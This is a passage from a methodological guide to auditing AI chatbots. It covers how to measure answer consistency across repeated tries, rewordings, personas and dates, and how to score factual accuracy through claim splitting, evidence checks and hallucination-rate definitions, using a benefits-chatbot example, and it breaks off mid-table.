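*Spread over clusters of meaning*, which researchers often call semantic entropy, uses the same groups. If p is a group's share of the answers, the spread is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the groups. It is 0 when every answer means the same thing, 1 when the answers divide equally between two meanings, and 2 when they divide equally among four. The ten answers above have a spread of 1.16.

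The *share of questions right on all k tries* also requires a correct answer to compare against. An auditor who has tried a question n times and got c right answers can estimate the chance that k tries would all be right. The estimate is the number of ways to choose k tries from the c right ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with six tries per prompt and k = 4. If a model gets a prompt right five times out of six, its accuracy on that prompt is 83%, but its score under this formula is 5/15, or one third.

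These measures can distinguish between the two chatbots described earlier, which are both right 90% of the time but fail in different patterns. The figures are based on the assumption that tries are independent.

| Measure | Same tenth of questions always wrong | Every question wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all five tries | 90% | 59% |
| Right on at least one of five tries | 90% | almost 100% |
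| Majority of five tries right | 90% | 99% |
| Two tries get the same verdict | 100% | 82% |

The 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power. With ten tries it would fall to 35%, so an all-tries rate is hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the number of tries. Both chatbots would score about 90% in an audit that asks each question once, so such an audit cannot distinguish them.

### Why text similarity is a poor substitute

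Grouping answers by meaning is slow, so researchers with thousands of answers often score the texts' similarity by computer. One common score, *Jaccard similarity*, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both. The sentences "The income limit for a two-person household is $2,400 a month" and "The income limit for a two-person household is $2,000 a month" share nine of 11 distinct words and score 0.82, though one of them would lead an eligible family not to apply. "You qualify" and "Yes, apply now" share no words and score zero, though they give the same advice.

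*Embeddings* handle synonyms better. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists. But two long answers that differ only in a dollar figure, or in the word "not", will usually score close to 1. For questions with a definite answer, it is safer to extract the verdict, amount or date from each text and compare those.

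Even lists of extracted items can be hard to compare. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked 11 models to list the rules and conditions in instruction files written for AI systems. Repeated lists from the same model had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.22. Some of the disagreement was in the names, since a model could label the same item differently on different runs. Standardising the format of the names raised the average only to 0.25, but this did not catch synonyms, so it remains unclear how much of the remaining disagreement was real.

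### Repeating the same prompt

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether four small open models consistently refuse harmful requests. He sent each of 876 such requests to every model 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A model judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label.

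For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often fewer tries would give the same verdict as the majority of all 20. A single try matched it on 92.5% of prompts, three tries on 95.1% and ten tries on 97.8%. The 20 answers came from four temperatures, but a real service normally uses one. At temperature zero, a single try matched the majority of five on 98.7% of prompts, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate agreement because each try also counts towards the majority.

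The share of prompts that ever change label is harder to interpret, because it rises with the number of tries. A prompt that gets an unusual answer one time in ten will show a difference in 41% of five-try tests and 88% of 20-try tests. The share also depends on how the labels are defined. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, the average share across the models fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. When he merged it with refusal instead, the share fell to 11.4%. Some changes came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts.

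Consistency varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the requests about self-harm were. He suggests that the model's training gave it clear guidance on self-harm but left the boundary for copyright vague. An operator could respond by, for example, writing a clearer instruction for the unstable topic.

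In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) found even greater instability on university data-science questions. They ran 41 questions 100 times each and scored every answer on whether the model finished, whether the result was correct and whether its code ran. They measured instability as the standard deviation of these scores, scaled so that it reaches 1 when half the answers are perfect and half fail completely. For GPT-4o at temperature 1, it was 0.99 on medium-difficulty charting tasks and 1.00 on hard prediction tasks, so a single run on these questions was about as likely to fail completely as to give a perfect answer. On easy data-preparation tasks, it was zero. The experiments ran from March to June 2025 on OpenAI models that have since been replaced, and Ni and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to newer models.

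Repeating a question can also show which part of an answer varies. On one regression question, the models in the same study interpreted the coefficients correctly in 99 of 100 runs but failed to discuss statistical significance in 51. A checker who read only one answer would have had about an even chance of missing the problem.

Results were very different for programming. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models attempt each of 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. An automatic judge ran each program against hidden tests. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

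Repeating such problems adds little precision because it reduces only the within-question part of the variance formula in the previous section. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Doubling the number of problems would narrow it by 29%. They still recommend running each problem two or three times in a pilot, because an auditor who asks each question only once cannot tell how much of the variance comes from randomness.

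Treating all repeated answers as independent is a common mistake. In this study, it gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the same fixed list of problems.

Safety auditors also repeat prompts to estimate how often a model fails. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, put about 90 risky prompts to four models, first three times each and then up to 100 times. For every model, fewer prompts got through the longer test without a failure. This is expected even if the failure rate stays the same, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 3% chance of failing at least once in three tries and a 63% chance in 100. The failure rate is more informative because it does not automatically rise with the number of tries.

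That rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Broadwater compared Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, using 9,000 answers from each at temperature zero.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

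Gemma often failed to refuse but gave a response that the judge did not consider harmful, while GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish 6% of the time. Gemma therefore looks either two and a half or 11 times worse than GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the definition of failure. Broadwater multiplies the rates by 100,000 to estimate the number of incidents in that many queries, but the estimate applies only to queries that resemble his 90 risky prompts.

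### Rewording the question

Kelly and colleagues combined repeated tries with variants of each question. Their test contains 544 prompts in 136 families, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, layout or other surface details. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

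The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but passed only 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five had at least one right answer in every family, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they completely lacked the skill. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher because the wrong answers were concentrated in certain families, especially those that required examining an image.

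Two features of the design limit what an auditor can conclude from the 86%. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a panel had got it wrong, so the rate does not describe everyday questions. Requiring 16 right answers also magnifies labelling error. When a second model reviewed the failures, it flagged about 0.3% of all answers as possibly right. If labelling errors occurred at random at that rate, nearly 5% of flawless families would fail.

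Some variants also have different correct answers from the original, so the test measures whether a skill carries over to closely related questions. This matters because changing one word can change the task. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that one-word substitutions in everyday reasoning problems raised or lowered the accuracy of both people and models, even when the problems seemed to require the same knowledge.

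The effect of option order is easier to isolate, because reversing a list doesn't change the question's meaning. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, reversed the options for a question about how much attention people pay to politics. This lowered the share of people who chose a given answer by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 10.6 points for a Mistral model and 0.3 points for an OpenAI model.

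Small effects of wording are hard to detect. Zhou and colleagues compared a detailed prompt with a minimal one on their 99 problems and calculated that a difference in accuracy had to be about 5 points or more for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An audit of 100 benefits questions could therefore miss an effect of wording that matters to many residents.

### Asking as different users

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, tested whether models present different facts to different people. They gave 19 models a description of an imaginary user, including details such as age, sex and occupation, and asked for five facts about a topic with a source for each. They used 100 of these personas and 15 topics, for a total of 28,500 queries. For each model and topic, they used embeddings to compare the answers for every pair of personas.

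The models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.91 for Grok-3, with a mean of 0.87. By topic, the job market had the lowest average (0.79) and G7 leaders had the highest (0.90).

Banyas and colleagues don't report how similar the answers are when the same persona asks the same question twice. The models ran at their default temperatures, so the answers would have varied anyway, and a score of 0.87 could reflect tailoring to the user, ordinary randomness or both. The researchers could easily check this by having each persona ask twice, then comparing the average similarity of answers to the same persona with that of answers to different personas. Only the gap between the two averages would show an effect of identity.

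The task also lets the model choose which facts to include. A retired teacher and a young welder could receive different but entirely true lists of facts about the job market, and some of that tailoring might be useful. Contradictions are more worrying, as when Gemma 3 4B's output for one persona described labour force participation among older workers as "rising steadily" and its output for another described it as recovering after a sharp fall during the pandemic. An embedding score does not distinguish such a contradiction from a harmless change of subject.

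### Asking on different days

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is a set of just over 100 short tests, from naming birds to solving logic puzzles. The paper reports results for 16 models from 17 to 31 August 2026, with most models tested daily and the more expensive ones less often. The models' scores changed from day to day, and some models changed places in the ranking. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GPT-5.5 on 17 August but behind it on 23 and 26 August.

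Randomness could easily explain this. Each model gets one try at each test per run, and these two averaged 73% and 72%. If the within-question variance is 0.03, as for the benefits chatbot in the previous section, the difference between two models' scores on 102 tests would have a standard error of 2.4 points. A model that was truly 1 point worse would then come out ahead on about a third of days. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues interpret the fluctuations as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release, but report no significance test.

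The timing of a change in score can provide extra evidence. In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests that this change may have caused the fall, but random variation could also produce a slight fall on a single day.

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) collected a same-day baseline in *Don't Measure Once*. They put 32 German-language consumer questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity over about 45 days and recorded the websites that each answer cited. From one day to the next, the Jaccard similarity of the cited sources averaged between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the subject. When they asked the same questions up to ten times within 24 hours, the averages were similar, between 0.32 and 0.43, so nearly all of the apparent daily change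 was ordinary variation between answers to the same question.

Schulte and colleagues' results for brand names show why the baseline should come from the same days as the main series. Brands overlapped less within a day (0.33 to 0.48) than between days (0.45 to 0.59). Change over time could not produce this, so the two collections must have differed in some other way. The researchers gathered the repeats in late March, after the daily series had ended. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also asks its questions daily, so it needs a same-day baseline too.

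### Testing for a real change

A hypothesis test can separate a real change from ordinary variation. The auditor assumes that the date makes no difference to the answers (the null hypothesis), then calculates how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise if that were true.

Suppose the benefits chatbot answers the same question ten times on Monday and ten times on Friday, and says "eligible" nine times on Monday but three times on Friday. If the date makes no difference, the labels "Monday" and "Friday" are arbitrary, so the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the 20 answers into two random groups of ten. Only 2% of shuffles produce a gap of six or more in either direction. This percentage is the *p-value*, and auditors conventionally treat a value below 5% as evidence of a real change. This procedure, called a *permutation test*, works equally well for comparing two wordings or two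 groups of users.

For a list of 100 questions, separate tests at the 5% level would raise about five false alarms even if nothing had changed. A single test of the whole list avoids this. The auditor adds up the sizes of the gaps across all the questions, then recalculates the total many times with the dates shuffled separately within each question, so that easy and hard questions never mix. If the real total is larger than 95% of the shuffled totals, the answers to at least one question have probably changed.

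An auditor who tries each question only once per day, as in GardenBench, can still look at the direction of the changes. Suppose 20 questions switch between right and wrong from one date to the next. Without a real change, each switch is equally likely to go either way, so 11 losses and nine gains would not be unusual. A split at least as uneven as 16 to four would happen about 1% of the time. This test can detect a net rise or fall in accuracy, but not an update that fixes ten answers and breaks ten others.

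These tests assume that answers from the same day are independent, but they may not be. Heavy server load could affect a whole afternoon's answers, as Thinking Machines' work on rounding suggests. An auditor testing whether an update mattered should collect answers on several days before and after it, and shuffle whole days instead of single answers. Three days on each side are too few, because six days can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and even the most extreme result has a p-value of 10%. With four days on each side there are 70 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 3%.

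Zhou and colleagues used a related method, the *bootstrap*, to compare models. They repeatedly drew random samples of problems, and of runs within each problem, and counted how often one model beat another. Of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking, 12 were too close to tell apart. The same calculation could compare results from two dates.

### When the model does not answer

In most repeated-query experiments, some queries return no answer, which may be because the model refuses, the connection fails, or the answer takes too long. Difficult and sensitive questions tend to fail more often, so leaving out the failed queries changes the result. If failures were random, leaving them out would only make the sample smaller.

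Suppose half of the questions in an audit are easy, with pairwise agreement of 100%, and half are hard, with agreement of 60%. The true average is 80%. If half of the hard questions time out and the auditor drops them, the average rises to 87%, which overstates the chatbot's consistency.

The auditor can calculate the best and worst cases for accuracy when some answers are missing. If a chatbot answers 360 of 400 questions and gets 324 right, its accuracy is 90% on the questions it answered. Counting all 40 missing answers as wrong gives 81%, and counting them all as right gives 91%. Which figure matters most depends on the use, because a missing answer doesn't mislead a resident but doesn't help her either.

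In the experiment by Banyas and colleagues, 1,111 of the 28,500 queries had no valid answer after the first pass, and 78.7% of these concerned the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. One DeepSeek model, Chat V3, failed to answer 83 of the 100 personas on that topic. Further passes reduced the number of missing answers to 108, which the researchers report excluding. Retrying makes the data more complete but hides how often a user would have received no valid answer on the first attempt.

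The exclusion also seems to have been incomplete. DeepSeek Chat V3 scored 0.68 on this topic, compared with its average of 0.87, and Banyas and colleagues mention that 13 of its outputs were error messages. They compared 74,250 pairs for the model, which is every possible pair of 100 outputs on each of 15 topics, so they probably included the error messages. In that case, 23% of the pairs on this topic compared an error message with a real answer. If those pairs scored close to zero, the real answers had an average similarity of about 0.88, and the model was no less consistent on the conflict than on other subjects.

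The auditor's own software can also cause missing answers. After all 27 attempts with one DeepSeek model failed, Sarkar reported that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible. He later noticed that his program timed out after 60 seconds, which may be too short for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. He withdrew the claim but could not check the explanation, because the provider had retired the model. GardenBench counts any answer that takes more than five minutes as wrong, and one model, Kimi K2.6, exceeded the limit on 8% of tasks. Slower servers would therefore lower that model's measured accuracy, even if its answers were no worse.

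The simplest remedy is to record refusals, timeouts and errors as separate outcomes and report how many there were for each topic. If a few gaps remain, the auditor can drop the affected questions for every model, so that all models are tested on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues dropped one of their 100 problems for every model after five requests returned nothing, and confirmed that this changed no model's score by more than 0.72 points.

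### Consistency, truth and harmless variation

A model can repeat the same mistake every time, as the benefits chatbot does when it always quotes last year's income limit. Ni and colleagues found a real case when they asked models to chart course ratings. The charts met most of the marking criteria in most of the 100 runs, but none had acceptable axis scales. Sarkar compared two Mistral models on files whose authors had marked the rules explicitly. The larger model's lists agreed with each other slightly more (0.80 against 0.77), but it found only 84% of the marked items, compared with 94% for the smaller model.

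Agreement among different models is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* reports that a range of models made remarkably similar errors on the same problems, so five models that agree on an answer may all be making the same mistake.

If a question has only one right answer, inconsistent answers prove that some of them are wrong. If the most common verdict appears in seven of ten tries, at least three answers are wrong, whichever verdict is right. An auditor can therefore use repeated queries to detect errors before looking up the rules, but must still check consistent answers against the rules.

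Variation is harmless when the answers differ only in wording or when many answers are equally good. Schulte and colleagues found low overlap in the brands that AI search engines named in answers about sporting goods, and attribute it to the large number of interchangeable running shoes. A change in the list matters little to a shopper, although it may matter a great deal to a shoe company.

Models can be too consistent for researchers who use them to imitate survey respondents and want their answers to vary as people's do. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, people gave the same answer to reworded questions about their values about 85% of the time. One model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight did so 100% of the time.

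## Studies of how factual accuracy is labelled

An auditor can easily check an answer against the facts when it is a single date or amount. A long answer may contain 20 statements, some true and some false, so researchers usually split it into separate claims, check each one and combine the results.

### From one answer to a score

Suppose the benefits chatbot tells the mother who earns $2,100 a month: "Heating help makes a real difference in winter. Two-person households qualify if they earn less than $2,400 a month, up from $2,000 last year. You can apply online or at a county office, and most families hear back within ten days."

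The checker first splits the text into single statements and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "Up from $2,000 last year" becomes "Last year's income limit for a two-person household was $2,000". The checker drops the opening sentence because it is an opinion, then looks for evidence on each of the five remaining claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The limit for a two-person household is $2,400 a month | Current rules | True |
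| Last year's limit was $2,000 | Last year's rules | True |
| Residents can apply online | Application page | True |
| Residents can apply at a county office | Notice that the offices no longer take applications | False |
| Most families hear back within ten days | None, because the state publishes no waiting times | Unverifiable |

The last step is to turn the labels into a score. Three of the five claims are true, so the answer scores 60% if the checker counts the unverifiable claim as false, 75% if the checker leaves it out, and 80% if the checker counts it as true.

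Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. It checks the claims in a biography against a reference text, such as the subject's Wikipedia article. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which uses web searches instead of a reference text and can check answers on any subject. VeriScore, also from 2024, tries to extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

### Errors in splitting

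Language models now do most of the splitting of answers into claims, and they restate individual claims well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original, and another 13 were accurate but needed the surrounding text to make sense.

The division into claims is much less stable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. These differences can change the score, because the number of claims is its denominator. For example, an answer might contain three true claims and the sentence "You can apply online or at a county office", of which only one part is true. If the splitter divides that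 sentence into two claims, one claim in five is false. If it leaves the sentence whole, one in four is false, provided that the checker notices the error. The checker may well miss it, since *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models tended to accept compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them.

*DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter can hide an error by changing the claim it extracts. If a chatbot gives a limit as $2,000 when the correct figure is $2,400, and the splitter writes down $2,400, the checker will mark the claim true. An auditor can catch such changes by comparing a sample of the extracted claims with the original text.

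### Errors in finding evidence

A true claim can look false if a search finds no evidence for it. Amatya and colleagues scored biographies written by a small Llama model and by several versions of it that they had trained to be more factual. When they checked the claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for every version that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the versions changed. None of the training methods changed the scores of long answers by nearly as much.

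Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore's labels were correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates held generally, about 72% of the claims in a set of answers with a score of 60% would actually be supported.

The two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims, and specialists do not necessarily do better. Experts with fact-checking experience labelled about 300 claims for *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots' answers about politics and current events. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim, such as how many governments must have said something before "most states" is accurate.

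Senior fact-checkers later reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had accepted and a model judge had rejected. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim had a flaw or ambiguity. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

Auditors can measure how often their checkers make mistakes by hiding claims with known answers among the claims to be checked. *DeepFact* (2026) did this with PhD-level specialists. It made many of the false ones by inserting an error into a claim, which is much easier than establishing whether a new claim is true.

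### Claim rate and answer rate

If a share p of claims is false, an answer with n independent claims has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one false claim. For example, if 2% of claims are false and each answer contains 20 claims, about 33% of answers contain at least one false claim.

Real errors tend to cluster, however, and the rate of false claims alone does not show how much. The same 2% could mean that 2% of answers are entirely false and the rest have no errors, or that 40% of answers contain one false claim each.

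Wilde and colleagues report both rates for four models, each of which answered 3,135 prompts with web search available. The last column is calculated from their figures using the formula above.

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 50% |
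| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 11% |

Claude has the highest rate of false claims, but Grok has a slightly larger share of answers with an error because its answers are longer. This difference in share is small enough to be chance. Length has a larger effect on the comparison between Grok and Gemini. Their rates of false claims are close, but Grok's answers contain an error far more often, mainly because they make 19 claims, compared with 11 or 12 in Gemini's.

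A model judge assigned these labels and tended to reject claims that experts accepted, so the true rates may be lower. Some prompts were also designed to be difficult, so the table does not show how often the models mislead ordinary users.

The claim rate helps developers compare answers of different lengths. The answer rate is closer to what a resident experiences, but an answer with one wrong office hour counts the same as one that is completely false.

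### Unverifiable and irrelevant claims

Experts for *NewsBench* label a claim true unless clear evidence contradicts it, whereas VeriScore gives credit only for claims that the evidence supports. A chatbot that makes many vague, unverifiable claims would therefore do well on *NewsBench* and badly on VeriScore. An auditor can avoid this discrepancy by reporting unverifiable claims as a separate category. For the heating answer, this gives 60% true, 20% false and 20% unverifiable.

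Irrelevant claims can also distort the score, because a chatbot could raise its share of true claims by adding well-known facts that don't address the prompt. When Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for such claims, scores for long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a more varied set of questions. These figures are upper limits on the distortion, because human labellers judged only 55% of the claims that the filter removed to be irrelevant.

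Some answers contain no checkable claims. One version of the Llama model had learned to reply in a word or two, and about 87% of its answers to the varied questions contained no claim that VeriScore could extract. Its score was 10% when the researchers counted these answers as zero and 78% when they excluded them.

### Refusals and the hallucination rate

Studies can count a refusal as an error, leave it out of the calculation or give it its own category. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, uses a separate category. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would have tied on accuracy alone, since each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the test's questions, but Llama gave false answers to 30% and Gemma to 59%. Llama declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, while Gemma almost always guessed.

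Companies often report a "hallucination rate", which many readers take to be the share of answers that are false. It has a different meaning in AA-Omniscience, a widely cited test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions to each model without web search and told it to answer only if it was confident. A model judge labels each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply of "25" when the correct figure is 24.8, for example, is partially correct. The test has three main measures:

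- Accuracy = correct / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but a very accurate model can still have a high rate.

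Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between these figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which leaves 9% partially correct or unanswered. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that knows much less but usually declines to answer when unsure.

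| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partially correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Imaginary cautious model | 20% | 12% | 68% | 15% |

Both models give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, but one has nearly four times the hallucination rate of the other.

The net score combines knowledge and caution, so it can stay the same when both change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than its predecessor (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The shares of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly therefore each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, which left the net score unchanged.

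Hallucination rates from one test may not predict results on another. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. *NewsBench* ranks the same three models in the opposite order. The two tests use different denominators. AA-Omniscience also uses questions that only an expert should be able to answer, while *NewsBench* lets models look things up.

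A rate is hard to interpret without a definition. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again within two days. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI's technical document on the model did not even give the number of test items.

### Dates, serious errors and sources

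A claim can be true on the day a chatbot makes it and false a month later. If the benefits chatbot gave the income limit as $2,000 in December, a checker who used the January rules would wrongly mark the answer as an error. *NewsBench* avoids this by giving checkers the date of each answer and asking them to judge it by the information available then. An auditor working from a log should do the same and save a copy of the rules in force on each date, since official pages often change without notice.

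Most claim-based scores give every error the same weight. A wrong income limit could make the mother miss out on the grant, while a wrong figure for last year's limit would do no harm. If one in five false claims is serious, then 0.4% of claims in the earlier example are seriously false, down from 2% that are false at all, and 8% of answers contain a serious error, compared with 33% that contain any error. The rubric has to define "serious" before the checkers start. For the benefits chatbot, an error could count as serious if it could change what a resident does.

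Omissions can be as serious as false claims, but an auditor cannot find them by checking only the claims an answer makes. To measure them, the auditor needs a list of the facts that a good answer should contain.

Auditors must also decide whether to check claims against the world or against the documents the chatbot received. Suppose the operator gave the benefits chatbot last year's rules. An answer of $2,000 would then be false even though it is faithful to those rules, and the correct answer, $2,400, would be unfaithful. Residents need to know whether the answer is true, and developers also need to know whether it is faithful so that they can tell whether to fix the documents or the model.

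### Multiple choice and free answers on public health

In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency tested the same questions in two formats. Their test, PubHealthBench, has about 8,000 questions, which a language model wrote from 687 British government documents on subjects such as vaccines and food safety. Each question has one correct option and six wrong ones. Staff reviewed a random sample of 800 questions and found about 5.5% invalid, usually because another option was just as good as the "correct" one.

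When the researchers then removed the options from 760 of the reviewed questions and asked 24 models to answer in their own words, every model did worse.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 88% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% |

GPT-4.5 had the best multiple-choice score but was 15 points behind o1 on free answers, which shows how much the format can matter. Part of the gap between formats is a real difference in difficulty, because the options can cue the right answer or let a model eliminate wrong ones. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

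The rest of the gap comes from stricter marking. The judge, another language model, failed any free answer that omitted a key detail or added information not in six passages of official guidance. A model could therefore give the right vaccination schedule, add a true fact from elsewhere and fail. Harris and colleagues say that most failures involved omissions or contradictions, and that unsupported additions were a smaller problem. The prompts also differed, as only the multiple-choice version specified the date of the guidance. Marking the free answers only on whether they matched the correct option would show how much of the gap was due to the stricter rubric.

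The judge was more than 99% accurate on a test of 10,517 answers, but the researchers had made those answers by inserting correct or incorrect options into templates. Real answers mix correct advice with omissions and extra details, so they are probably harder to judge.

Refusals also affected the multiple-choice ranking. GPT-4o scored 92% on the questions it answered and tied with o1 for fourth place. Counting its refusals as errors lowered its score to 81% and its rank to 18th.

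### CitizenQuery-UK

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* applies claim splitting to questions about British public services. Its dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, contains 22,066 questions and expected answers. A language model wrote them from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the government's website, with nine questions for each page. It wrote each question for an imaginary person with a given age, education and income, imitating the style of real posts on sites such as Reddit.

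Scoring starts with a small classifier that removes refusals, which the researchers report separately. A language model then splits each remaining answer into claims and checks them against the expected answer. The factuality score, called F1, combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. Finally, the researchers measure length by subtracting the number of facts in the expected answer from the number of claims in the model's answer.

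Average factuality scores for the 11 models ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 when the prompt contained no sample answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average, and its answers contained 17 more claims than the expected answers. Measured refusal rates were between 0% and 1.4%. The classifier wrongly flagged about 0.7% of valid answers as refusals, and only Kimi K2 clearly refused more often than these errors could explain.

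The recall formula counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts. For example, the expected answer might give the income limit, the deadline, the required documents and the address of the application page. An answer that made four supported claims about the income limit would get a perfect score without mentioning the deadline. The score may therefore reward repetition and excessive length, which the researchers intended it to penalise. When they added three sample answers to the prompt, six models gave shorter answers, and five of those models scored lower.

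A true claim that is missing from the expected answer counts as unsupported. The researchers defend this approach by arguing that gov.uk is the only authoritative source for such questions and that web searches can return false or outdated pages. But the score depends on expected answers that a language model wrote, and people reviewed only 100 of the pairs. Even if they had found no mistakes, up to 3% of the expected answers could still be wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that changes to gov.uk will make the dataset outdated almost immediately.

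### What synthetic questions can stand for

Synthetic questions are useful for comparing models on the same material. They can cover topics that might not appear in a month of real traffic, and each one comes with an answer and a source page. An operator can also generate new questions whenever the rules change.

Tests built from a website's pages cannot show how often users receive wrong answers, because the number of test questions on each topic does not reflect how often users ask about it. Suppose a website has one page about a heating grant and nine about rarely needed permits, and a test draws the same number of questions from each page. A chatbot that gets half of the grant questions and all of the permit questions right would score 95%. If 60% of users' questions were about the grant, the chatbot would answer only 70% of users' questions correctly.

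An auditor with access to a traffic log could correct this by weighting each topic by its share of the traffic, as in a stratified sample. The auditor should also treat the nine questions from each page as a cluster.

Weighting cannot add kinds of questions that the generator never produces. A question written from a gov.uk page has an answer on that page, but real residents leave out their income, misunderstand which benefit they receive, or ask about situations that no page covers. In these cases, the best response may be to ask for more information or admit that the rules are unclear. A test in which every question has an answer cannot measure how well a chatbot does this.

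## Studies of how appropriateness is labelled

A checker can look up the income limit for a heating grant, but not whether an answer suits the person who asked. A paragraph of regulation could be ideal for a caseworker who has to quote the rule but useless to a mother who struggles to read English. An answer that suits her would not suit a Spanish speaker or a resident of the next state. People therefore have to judge appropriateness case by case. They need criteria that different checkers can apply in the same way, and a policy for cases where they still disagree.

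### Turning "suits the asker" into questions

Checkers who are asked only "Is this answer appropriate?" each have to decide what "appropriate" means. A rubric replaces that question with narrower ones that a checker can settle by reading the answer. Four questions cover most of what the mother needs from the benefits chatbot.

| Question for the checker | Example of a pass | Example of a fail |
|---|---|---|
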